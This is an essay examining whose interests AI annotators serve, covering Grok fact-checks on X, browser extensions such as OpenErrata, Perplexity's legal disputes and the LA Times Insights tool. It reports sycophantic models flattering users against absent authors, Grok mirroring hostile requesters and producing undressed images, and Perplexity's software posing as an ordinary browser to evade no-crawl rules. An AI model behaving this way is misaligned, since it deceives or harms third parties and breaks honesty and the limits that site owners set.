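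An earlier version, based on 100 posts, reported worse results for the bots. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. People still quote those numbers, but the later ones come from a larger sample, in which most of Grok's shortfall disappears.

Many of the disagreements behind the 57.9% agreement figure are mild, so Grok was not necessarily wrong about the rest. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6%. At least one bot had to be wrong when the verdicts were opposite, so about one in seven of these posts received a seriously mistaken verdict.

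The same paper reports that versions of Grok queried through the API, the interface for developers, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Some of that difference may come from newer models, and some may come from how xAI had set up the public bot. If the setup contributed, authors on X were getting worse answers than the company's technology could provide.

These results are already out of date. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covers the model's release in August 2026, by which time xAI had become SpaceXAI. Chatbots still made many errors in tests this year. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, on 10 false claims from the news. As a group, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In May, Bloomberg Government's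 *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error.

Neither test measured how often a chatbot tagged under a true post wrongly rejects it, which is what the post's author would most want to know. NewsGuard tested only false claims, so its figure shows only how often chatbots endorse falsehoods. Forum AI asked chatbots questions directly instead of tagging them under posts. The recheck of Grok's answers from early 2026 is better evidence, even though it used another AI system as the judge.

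Timing probably matters as much as the model. A chatbot does best once a person has already checked the claim, but people often call on it earlier. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on false claims, Grok correctly debunked some of them by citing articles Full Fact had already published online. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar mixture during this year's war in Iran, with some accurate replies that cited fact-checkers and some plain failures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the shorter conflict of June 2025 and found inaccurate and contradictory answers.

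For example, the photographs of the Los Angeles protests in Newsom's post were real, but AI chatbots wrongly contradicted them before a correction came. Indicator, which runs a public tracker of the posts that people most often ask Grok to check, strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict. It accepts that Grok may be right more often than not over a large number of posts. That average is useful to a researcher, but an author is affected by the one answer under their own post.

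Readers often can't easily check that answer. Only 30.4% of the replies that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, which also leaves the post's author with nothing specific to rebut.

Even so, the answers change what people believe. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States and found that reading the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Naming Grok as the source split the response along party lines. PsyPost describes an older experiment in which people saw ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 political headlines, half of them true, and the verdicts could lower trust in the true headlines. Together, the results suggest that whether an annotator helps or harms honest authors depends on its accuracy.

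### What the requester can change

The requester can steer a chatbot's verdict by how they word the question. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed one argument over a post that compared education statistics for two Indian states. One user asked Grok, which seemed to endorse the post and said there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another asked Perplexity, which also found the claim true. A third asked Perplexity a different question about the same post and got a different response, and a more detailed prompt led it to answer that comparing the two states directly might be misleading. Each requester could cite an answer as independent support, and the post's author replied to critics with a screenshot of a favourable one.

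Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, observed that Grok also almost always copied the tone and language of the person asking. A jeering question about a post can therefore expose its author to a jeering answer from a chatbot that other readers may consider neutral. The most extreme requests came in the winter of 2025–26, when, as Masnick and Bode recount, users got Grok to undress people in photographs and post the results publicly.

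A chatbot can also slant its answers towards a requester who hasn't asked it to. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers shifted towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small and was measured in private chats with a different product. But in a public thread, the same kind of adjustment would give all readers an answer fitted to one person's politics, and they would have no way to notice.

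Calling on a bot may also protect the requester from personal attacks. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 replies that corrected false claims about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and election fraud. In 50 of them users wrote the correction themselves, and in the other 50 they called on Grok or relied on its answer. Within 24 hours, 36 of the people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, while none of those who used Grok had.

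A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that Grok caused it. The people who chose to involve Grok may have differed from those who didn't, and Caramancion could not observe their motives. The Grok group also included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which gives less offence than telling someone they are wrong. The count included only attacks on the person making the correction, not insults aimed at the bot. With 10 replies of each type per topic, the sample is too small to show whether the pattern holds for any one topic.

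If the effect is real, it benefits the requester and somewhat harms the author. Someone who tags Grok can start a dispute and stay out of it, while a person who corrects a post in their own words can be questioned, persuaded or embarrassed, and has a reputation to think about.

### What the company can change

This influence exists only as far as xAI permits it, and the company has several times changed what every requester receives. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company. He blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

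Even if that explanation is complete, one employee was able to alter the evidence behind Grok's answers across X. A user who asked whether a post by Musk was true would have received an answer that left out some of his critics, and nothing in the thread would have revealed the omission. Musk owned the company and was one of the most prominent authors on the platform, so the instruction protected a particular author from the annotator in a way that no ordinary author could have arranged.

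*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the company deliberately gave Grok new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. If an author works for a newspaper or cites one, a chatbot following such an instruction would discount their evidence before anyone had asked it a question.

The same month, Grok posted antisemitic and extremist replies. xAI tested Grok's instructions by removing them one at a time and published the lines it held responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that in certain circumstances these lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to make an answer "engaging to the user" (Storyboard18, *Elon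 Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*). Grok had mirrored people partly because xAI, the deployer, told it to, which gave whoever was posting in the thread influence over the annotation until xAI deleted those lines.

A chatbot's published instructions do not fully predict its behaviour. Also in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said this was not the policy it wanted for "a truth-seeking AI". It added a line to the prompt against the behaviour and promised to fix the underlying model, according to The Decoder (2025).

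More recent evidence points to the choice of sources. In October 2026, the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked AI models to pick candidates in almost 500 American elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of races and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. The researchers forced the models to choose and used the API instead of the bot on X, so these percentages do not measure bias in fact-checks. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web, which suggests that its preference came largely from what it found when it searched. The article also says the researchers noticed that some of their queries to Grok carried extra instructions that they had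 not written and could not see.

The requester is therefore one of the bot's principals, but has less authority over it than xAI. On X, the requester chooses which author to question and how to word the question, and usually only a few other people read the answer. xAI decides which sources the bot relies on, how far it humours the requester, and whether it may tell an author that they were right.

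## Whom does a browser assistant serve?

When someone reading an article online doubts a sentence, they can ask an assistant in their browser whether it is true. The answer appears in a side panel that only the reader sees, so the reader has a stronger claim to be the principal than a requester on X does. The answer is much like a note pencilled in the reader's own copy of a book, and authors have never had a say over such notes.

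The comparison holds only while the note stays private, but some browser tools save their answers and show them to other people. Website owners also dispute whether software reading a page for someone counts as that person's own visit.

### A check that only the reader sees

*Introducing "Is this true?"* (Young, 2025) describes a browser extension that comes close to the purely private case. The reader highlights a sentence, right-clicks and picks "Is this true?", and a small box appears with an assessment and some background. Young wanted the tool for personal use because looking up a fact took about 30 keystrokes, while the extension needs three clicks.

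The extension passes the sentence to Perplexity and sorts the response under one of four labels:

- "Almost certainly true", for straightforward facts.
- "Requires more context", for opinions and for statements that depend on circumstances, such as "things are pricey right now".
- "I don't know", for questions that have an answer the model is unsure of, including predictions.
- "Recommended context", for statements that seem clearly wrong or leave out something vital.

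The tool has no "false" label. Young reasons that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. It may contain a wrong fact, be in dispute or merely give a wrong impression, and readers differ on which of these bothers them. Young also expected people to hate a tool that wrongly called things false. The labels are gentle on authors but rather imprecise. In April 2025, the claims that Rishi Sunak was prime minister and that Covid came from a lab would both have received "Recommended context", although the first was wrong and the second was disputed.

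A mistake by such a tool does an author little harm, because it lowers only one reader's opinion of one sentence. That reader asked for the check, knows that an AI answered and still has the article open. But even here the reader is not the only principal. Young chose the labels, and a reader who wants a flat verdict cannot get one. The first version also required permission to read all the reader's data on every web page, which Young explained as a shortcut in a tool built in about a week. The reader has to trust the deployer a good deal before the assistant can help.

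### Loyalty to the reader

An assistant that tries to please its reader may do so at the author's expense. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The chatbots were more positive about the same text when the user said they really liked it or had written it, and more negative when the user said they really disliked it or had not written it.

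A web page's author fails this test because the person asking did not write the page. A reader who turns to the assistant in irritation will often also reveal that they dislike the page.

Later work looked at people in conflict with someone who was not there. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models moral disputes, each told once from either side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. In a companion study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings has a commercial reason to let it side with the reader.

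These results apply only partly to web pages. In a personal quarrel the model gets only one side's account, whereas a browser assistant can check the author's own words. The studies also used models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how the bias works than of how large it is now. OpenAI's rule against taking sides unasked applies here too, but only the user sees the answer, so nobody else can point out if it is unfair to the author.

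The tool's design also affects how much the model can flatter the reader. A reader who highlights a sentence and picks a fixed question from a menu reveals much less opinion for the model to flatter than one who types "why is this idiot wrong?" But a sentence is easy to misread out of context, so the developer of OpenErrata, another extension, sends the model the whole post.

### One reader's check, shown to everyone

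lc, a pseudonymous member of the discussion forum LessWrong, announced OpenErrata there in February 2026 and published it through a company called ZeroPath. People could already paste everything they read into a chatbot, but a careful check takes minutes and many readers of the same post would repeat the same work. OpenErrata lets them share it.

A reader opens a post and starts an investigation with a personal key, which charges the cost to their own OpenAI account. The extension sends the full text to one of OpenAI's models. In a single run, the model picks out factual claims, investigates them with web searches and returns each objection tied to the exact words in question. OpenErrata saves the result, so anyone else with the extension who opens the post immediately sees red lines under the disputed words, even without a key. Hovering over a line shows a summary, and clicking on it opens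 the full reasoning and links to sources.

This is an overlay, an annotation that software draws on top of a page in the reader's browser without changing the page itself. Anyone without the extension, even the author, sees the page as usual. Genius and Hypothesis offered earlier overlays written by people, though one LessWrong commenter thought that web annotation had never really caught on.

According to ZeroPath's store listing for *OpenErrata* (2026), the model flags only claims with concrete evidence against them and leaves disputed claims, jokes and ambiguity alone. Nothing appears on posts where it finds no errors, so an accurate author sees no response, as with the bots that write notes on X. But the prompt, reasoning and sources behind every investigation are public, which gives an author something specific to rebut. Most of Grok's replies don't provide that.

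As an overlay shares its corrections with more readers, its deployer looks more like the principal. The first reader of a post chooses it and pays for the check, but the developer decides, through the prompt, what counts as an error. This makes OpenErrata harder for a reader to steer than Grok, whose requesters word their own questions, and should make it less prone to flattering any one person. Later readers have even less control, because they agreed to see corrections in general when they installed the extension but never asked about this post.

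Sharing also makes each mistake last longer. When lc deleted saved results and ran the tool again, it often found other valid errors that it had missed the first time. A saved result is therefore only one of several the model might have produced, and every later reader sees the same one. Someone who doubts a private answer can ask again without affecting anyone else, but a bad answer in the shared store stays under the author's sentence until a new investigation or the operator replaces it.

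Few people saw these underlines. The Chrome store listed 19 users for the version of 5 March 2026. The audience could grow without more installations, because other websites can embed the corrections through lc's public interface.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Many people who replied to the announcement liked the idea. One said that within five minutes of getting the extension, it caught an apparent error that had already slightly influenced their beliefs. But the most detailed reply was hostile, and the argument that followed covered most of what can go wrong with a shared overlay.

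The critic first attacked the quality of the corrections. In one of lc's demonstrations, the tool objected to an article about giving up inherited land in Japan. The critic said the article's next sentence already answered the objection by explaining that the state accepts only land with some value. Another author said a disputed passage was supported by the figure directly beneath it, which the model apparently could not see. A third correction faulted a post for describing something eight months old as "almost one year" old. A commenter called this borderline pedantry because the timing did not affect the post's argument.

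Some of the mistakes came from the extension rather than the model. The extension flagged a post for saying that a study was published "earlier this month". It gave the study's date as 12 November 2025 and the post's as 16 January 2026, but the post had appeared on 3 December. The author's phrase was still slightly off, since the study had come out the month before, but a reader of the correction would have thought the author was two months out of date. lc attributed the mistake to a bug in how the extension collects information from the page. The user who reported it called it really dumb but still thought the tool was good enough to be useful.

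lc answered that the demonstrations were simply the first four or five corrections after the initial release, and that another comment about the Japanese article had led to a correction before the announcement went out. A reviewer at LessWrong had called one example a nitpick, and lc had left it in to represent the tool accurately. The critic replied that starting the count after the early tests was itself a form of selection, and that a responsible developer would have labelled the weak example as weak. By lc's account, the earlier corrections had been right about as often as the later ones. Neither gave a figure. lc pointed out that anyone could draw a random sample from the public data, but the critic was right that measuring a tool's error rate is first of all a job for the person releasing it.

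The sharper disagreement was about responsibility. Before the announcement, lc had posted a screenshot of a correction under an article by another member, GeneSmith, and asked whether the AI was right. GeneSmith said it was not. The critic cited this as a case of lc being wrong. lc objected that the tool had made the claim and lc had only asked about it. The critic called this "hiding behind grammar" and argued that the public question forced GeneSmith to either spend time on the AI's mistake or appear to ignore a valid criticism, when lc could have privately asked for help with a test. The exchange ended with lc announcing a ban on the critic.

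lc was right that asking a question differs from making an accusation. But the author's burden is much the same in both cases, because other readers see the challenge and wait for an answer. The distinction also disappears once the extension is working as intended. A red underline is an assertion, and nobody asks the author beforehand whether it is correct. An author who doesn't know about the overlay escapes the burden of replying only by losing the chance to reply.

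Another commenter thought LessWrong an especially poor place for the tool because its members often write about unusual or very new ideas, which language models tend to dismiss. ChatGPT had once told the commenter that a surgical procedure they had already undergone was "probably not" possible. OpenErrata's rule about concrete evidence should exclude such unsupported scepticism, if the model follows it.

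When asked who would check the fact-checker, the developer's side proposed an appeal process run entirely by AI, in which people could argue with the model and change the saved result. Other commenters suggested votes that would hide unpopular corrections, or a scoring system like the one on X, with raters who usually disagree. Later releases moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, revised the prompt to reduce false corrections, handled images better and added a website where people can search the corrections. The announced changes did not include an appeal process, but an author who knows about the site can now look for their own work there.

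### Is it the reader's own visit?

An assistant has to read a page to comment on it. Companies that make assistants argue that when software opens a page at someone's request, the person is the visitor and the software is only a tool. On this view, a website has no more reason to object to the assistant than to a browser that enlarges the text.

Perplexity made this argument in August 2025 after a complaint from Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare reported that it had set up new sites that barred all bots, using robots.txt files and other means, and that Perplexity still gave detailed answers about them. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared software, requests came from software disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity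 replied that it fetched pages because a user had asked about them, unlike a crawler that collects pages in bulk, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

The two complaints are separate. Even if Perplexity was acting for its users, that would not justify disguising software as a person's browser. A human representative can say whom they represent, and a site that receives an honest request can decide how to treat it.

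The same questions reached court when Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the store's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put the order on hold eight days later.

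At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in by itself, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026 the court sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. It focused on the word "access", which it took to mean entering a computer system. The law applies to "whoever" does this, which the judges read as meaning a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the user must have been the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of such software criminals.

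The court relied heavily on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for moving around the site. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. In an earlier case, by contrast, the systems of the company Power Ventures caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

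The judges, like the American Law Institute, saw the Assistant as a tool that a person was using, although people often call such an assistant the user's agent. The court also acknowledged that the user does not control the tool alone, because it "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The ruling settles, at least for now, who made the visit, but not whose wishes the Assistant follows when the user's directions differ from Perplexity's.

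### How far the ruling reaches

The judges limited their decision to access under the hacking laws and to the facts before them. They expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other kinds of law. Cooley notes that the result could change if an agent had more autonomy or if the company's servers communicated directly with the website's.

An assistant that comments on a page already open in the reader's browser is the annotator most like Comet. A service that uses its own servers to fetch the page, as in the tests Cloudflare described, has a weaker case, even though the reader may notice no difference. With OpenErrata, the first user's visit may well be that person's own, but the ruling doesn't help with the step authors object to, which is saving the result and showing it to later readers. That step doesn't involve access to the author's website.

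News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, had asked the court to decide the other way. In a brief supporting Amazon, it argued that a reader who hands over a password cannot grant a permission that belongs to the website. It also said that publishers need to tell people from bots, because advertisers pay to reach people and product links earn money only when someone follows them and buys. Perplexity made light of a similar point in its appeal, telling the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

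This is a serious loss for a newspaper, and it can also reduce the author's pay, which comes from the same revenue. But it has little to do with whether an annotation is fair. A publisher might welcome an assistant that misrepresents its columnists as long as readers still see the advertisements, and might block an accurate one if they don't.

Perplexity has also defended its software's output by arguing that the user is the actor. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that the company argued against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster that the end user, not the provider, extracts copyrighted material. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that it argued similarly when it asked a court to dismiss claims by the two newspapers, attributing the disputed outputs to users'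 queries and denying "any volitional conduct by Perplexity".

The argument that the reader is the only actor is less convincing when the software answers a question than when it visits a page. A reader who asks about a page knows which page the software will open, but cannot know what the software will say about the author. If the reader were the only actor in both cases, the reader would be responsible for a false statement about a columnist even though a company wrote the instructions, chose the model and supplied the statement.

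The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees a downside for readers even in the ruling on access. If readers are the visitors, websites may also be able to take legal action against them. The court said in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman worries that websites will respond by adding contractual barriers, and that people will risk breaking agreements they have never read. He also understands why a site that has clearly refused a certain kind of visitor might expect the law to support it.

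Amazon has since moved in that direction. It asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September 2026. The August ruling stands, and the case is back in the district court without a final judgment, because the appeal concerned only the temporary order. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

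If Amazon wins on contract, the argument that an assistant's visit counts as the reader's own visit will have protected Perplexity from one claim and left its users exposed to another. Authors would gain little directly, because a columnist or a LessWrong member does not write the terms of the site that carries their work, and a site that wins the right to keep assistants out can also let them in.

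## Whom does a publisher's annotation tool serve?

A publisher can install its own annotator instead of letting an outside assistant onto its pages. Every visitor then sees the annotation, or a button that leads to it, without adding anything to their browser. Unlike the maker of a browser extension, the publisher usually has a contract with the author. It also decides where the author may reply. A person whom Grok contradicts on X can reply in the same thread, but a columnist can reply beneath an annotation on a newspaper's website only if the newspaper provides the space.

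Newspapers have long surrounded columns with material the columnist did not choose, such as headlines, photographs and critical letters from readers. An AI rebuttal differs from those letters because the AI writes its objections on the publisher's instructions, whereas readers who write in have usually read the column and disagree with it.

### How the Los Angeles Times set up Insights

The Los Angeles Times launched its tool, Insights, on 3 March 2025. Patrick Soon-Shiong, who has owned the newspaper since 2018, announced it in *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025), together with a new label, "Voices", for anything written from a point of view, including reviews and news commentary. Insights would appear on some Voices pieces to show readers a range of "AI-enabled perspectives" next to the author's own.

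A reader who presses the Insights button first sees a label showing where the piece supposedly falls on the political spectrum. Below that are a summary of the author's argument and a list of opposing views, with links to sources. According to Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered Bias Meter*, the label is one of five, running from "Left" to "Right", and comes from the startup Particle. Models from Perplexity write the opposing views.

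Soon-Shiong gave CNN a different account of how the tool works. According to Reilly's *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*, he said that the newspaper's own content system, Graphene, analyses a piece word by word to determine its bias. The newspaper had built the scale with outside AI models and decades of its own articles. Both accounts could be true if Graphene passes the text to the suppliers, but they leave it unclear whose software chooses a label.

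Some of the labels surprised people. The columnist Matt Lewis, who calls himself a Reagan Republican, wrote that callousness was central to the second Trump administration, and Insights rated the column "center-left". Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, an Associated Press report, quotes Lewis's amused reply that he was a centre-left columnist "at least for a week". The rating is defensible as a description of the column rather than the columnist, since criticism of Trump comes more often from the left. Insights also gave a "centrist" label to an article by Scott Jennings, a Republican consultant, about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires. Reilly says the article made right-leaning points, which makes that label harder to defend.

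### The column about the Klan

Gustavo Arellano's column appeared on 25 February, six days before the newspaper launched Insights. A hundred years after four Klan-affiliated members were removed from Anaheim's council, the council had let the anniversary pass without comment, and Arellano argued that the city should remember that history. By early Tuesday 4 March, the newspaper's software had added an annotation to the column.

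Two of its items drew most of the criticism. One was the passage about local histories that explained the Klan as a product of white Protestant culture, and the other relayed unnamed critics' view that dwelling on the Klan distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. Ryan Mac, a technology reporter at the New York Times, posted screenshots on Bluesky and wrote that the AI had "'well, actually'-ed the KKK". The Los Angeles Times removed the annotation from the column a few hours later but kept the feature on other pieces, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day*.

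Many news reports left out the last four words of the passage about local histories, "minimizing its ideological threat". Arellano restored them, in italics, in a follow-up column on 7 March. With those words, the sentence describes people who played down the Klan. Arellano agreed that people in Orange County had done this since the 1920s and said the "AI actually got that right". In April the managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff that the passage "did not defend the KKK" and that its roundabout phrasing had led some people to misread it. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes Becerra as saying the coverage had made him angry.

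They were right about the sentence, but Insights had displayed it under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", where readers expect reasons to doubt the column. Arellano had complained that Anaheim preferred to forget, so evidence that local accounts had minimised the Klan supported the column, but the newspaper's template presented it as an objection. Clearer wording would not have fixed this. The annotator had found something relevant and accurate, but had to file it as an opposing view because the publisher had asked for those.

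### The owner and the newsroom

Soon-Shiong had seen neither the column nor the annotation when CNN interviewed him that Tuesday, and he had learned of the problem only hours after the annotation came down. He took the removal as proof that the system had "checks and balances", but a reporter at a rival newspaper had drawn attention to the problem. The removal showed that staff could take an annotation down quickly once outsiders complained, but not that they would have noticed a bad one themselves.

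By design, the newspaper's staff had little chance of noticing errors. Soon-Shiong told CNN that people did some checking but could hardly validate every annotation in real time at that scale, and he relied on readers to report errors. His letter also made clear that the editorial staff did not create the analysis. Matt Hamilton, vice-chair of the journalists' union at the newspaper, said that editors did not review the annotations before they went live. Futurism quotes his objection to "AI-generated analysis unvetted by editorial staff", which the union thought would reduce trust in the news. The union had repeatedly raised concerns about outside AI tools commenting on its members' journalism. It supported the aim of separating news from opinion but, according to The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI to defend*, thought the money should have gone to journalists.

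Soon-Shiong gave several reasons for wanting the tool. Before the launch, he said on a podcast with Jennings that a button would give the reader "both sides of that exact same story", according to Poynter, a journalism institute. He was then considering it for news as well as opinion. He told Fox News that a newspaper with only one side was an "echo chamber", and in the launch letter he also mentioned audience engagement. Reilly sees the tool as part of a wider effort to attract younger readers and conservatives. Critics such as the media columnist Margaret Sullivan thought Soon-Shiong was really pushing the newspaper towards Trump, which he denied.

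Whatever the motive, Insights allowed Soon-Shiong to add opposing views to the opinion pages without replacing the people who wrote them. He had blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024, and by the end of March 2025 all six journalists who had researched and written the newspaper's editorials had left, leaving only him and the executive editor, Terry Tang, on the editorial board. He was also recruiting conservative and moderate columnists, but recruiting takes longer, and a columnist can refuse to write what an owner wants.

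Insights was still in use on opinion pieces in April 2025, after the scandal, although Becerra was relieved that the Los Angeles Times had never launched a "real bias meter", by which he meant a graphic scale like the one on the website AllSides. The *L.A. Times Insights* page, which describes the feature and invites feedback, was still online in July 2026. It mentions no particular column, so the newspaper may have stopped annotating new pieces.

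### What readers gain

The best defence of Insights is that many people read only opinions they already share, and a button under a column lets them easily see another view. Lewis, whose work the tool had annotated, liked it and found the counterpoints "very fair". In another annotated article, the law professor Joan C. Williams argued that Democrats must learn to connect with working-class culture. The annotation mentioned strategists such as James Carville who want the party to avoid cultural distractions and talk only about the economy. A reader new to the debate would benefit from knowing that this camp exists.

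Readers did not ask for the feature, however. CTV News reported that comments on the announcement were overwhelmingly negative, and one long-standing subscriber told the newspaper to "just hire good journalists instead". Commenters are rarely typical readers, and most of these probably had no chance to try the tool. Better evidence would be how many people pressed the button and whether they were better informed afterward. The Associated Press asked the newspaper how readers were responding and got no answer.

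The benefit also depends on whether the other views are real and properly sourced. Reilly cites a review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. The review found mediocre sources, duplicate citations and points that did not appear in the sources cited for them. When a point is not in its cited source, the reader has not encountered another person's view. Omissions can also mislead. The counterpoints to Jennings's article did not mention that Trump had threatened to withhold federal aid from Los Angeles unless its leaders met his demands.

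The label may even work against the owner's stated purpose. Benton (2025) argues in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that the ratings make the newspaper's opinion pieces less persuasive because they increase "the cost of changing your mind". This is plausible, since a conservative who is half convinced by an argument about housing might be less willing to accept it after seeing it labeled "Left". A summary of the best opposing argument would not have that effect, so the newspaper could drop the label and keep the summary, which is the more useful part of the tool.

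### When opposition is automatic

False balance means presenting two positions as comparable when the case for one is much stronger. For years, reporters covering climate change paired a climate scientist with a sceptic, which gave audiences the impression that the field was evenly divided, even if every quotation was accurate. PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* similarly objects that Insights presents AI-written claims as though they were as valid as the column above them.

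An annotator that always supplies opposition is especially prone to this. An editor considering whether to commission a reply can first ask if there is a case to make, and drop the idea if there isn't. Insights has a section for different views, and the software fills it. On immigration policy, the software can easily do this honestly. Under Lewis's column, the annotation explained that supporters of limits on birthright citizenship and refugee admissions see them as protecting American workers. Millions of Americans hold that view, and Lewis's readers could weigh it against the column.

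Results are more mixed on other subjects. Walfisz's *The end of the op-ed*, published by Euronews, collects several examples. Jackie Calmes compared the Trump administration with Hannah Arendt's account of Nazi Germany. According to the annotation on her piece, Trump's actions "lack the systemic violence and ideological coherence of Hitler's regime". A historian might well make that point. LZ Granderson criticised the removal of LGBTQ+ imagery and education from government bodies. According to the annotation on his piece, conservative groups believe that policies of LGBTQ+ visibility promote "toxic normalization". That may correctly report what the groups believe, but it gives the reader only a slogan, without a reason to accept it.

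So the objection does not apply to every annotation, and Soon-Shiong is right that many columns have a serious other side. But Insights had no way to tell those columns from the rest. The obvious remedy is to let the annotator write nothing, as the note-writing bots on X can. The Los Angeles Times removed the annotation on Arellano's column by hand, but only after it had done damage.

### The author's page used against the author

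Even a reasonable rebuttal may be unfair to an author if it answers something the author did not write. The annotation on Williams's article also warned that "conceding on issues like climate action or LGBTQ+ rights" could demoralise the Democratic base. But Williams had given an example in which Democrats changed tactics to reach more people and "didn't abandon their vision of full LGBTQ+ rights". Walfisz leaves open whether the AI had understood her. A reader who saw only the annotation would probably think Williams wanted the party to give up those rights.

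The layout makes this more likely. Pressing the Insights button takes the reader past the article to the AI's summary and rebuttal at the bottom of the page, so a hurried reader can read the objections without reading the argument. An overlay such as OpenErrata at least shows the disputed words in context.

Columnists' main grievance is that they lend the newspaper their names and reputations, and it then uses the same page to attach a political label and counterarguments that no editor has checked. Mariel Garza, a former editorials editor who resigned over the blocked endorsement, came close to this when she said that writers object to "being categorized in simple and not necessarily helpful terms". Walfisz worries most that the tool takes away opinion writers' authority on their subjects. That complaint is weaker, because readers do not owe a columnist deference, and a newspaper is doing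 its job when it prints a strong reply to its own columnist. Soon-Shiong wrote in his letter that Insights "makes no judgment" on the quality of a piece or its viewpoint, but readers who find a list of objections under a column will reasonably suspect that it does.

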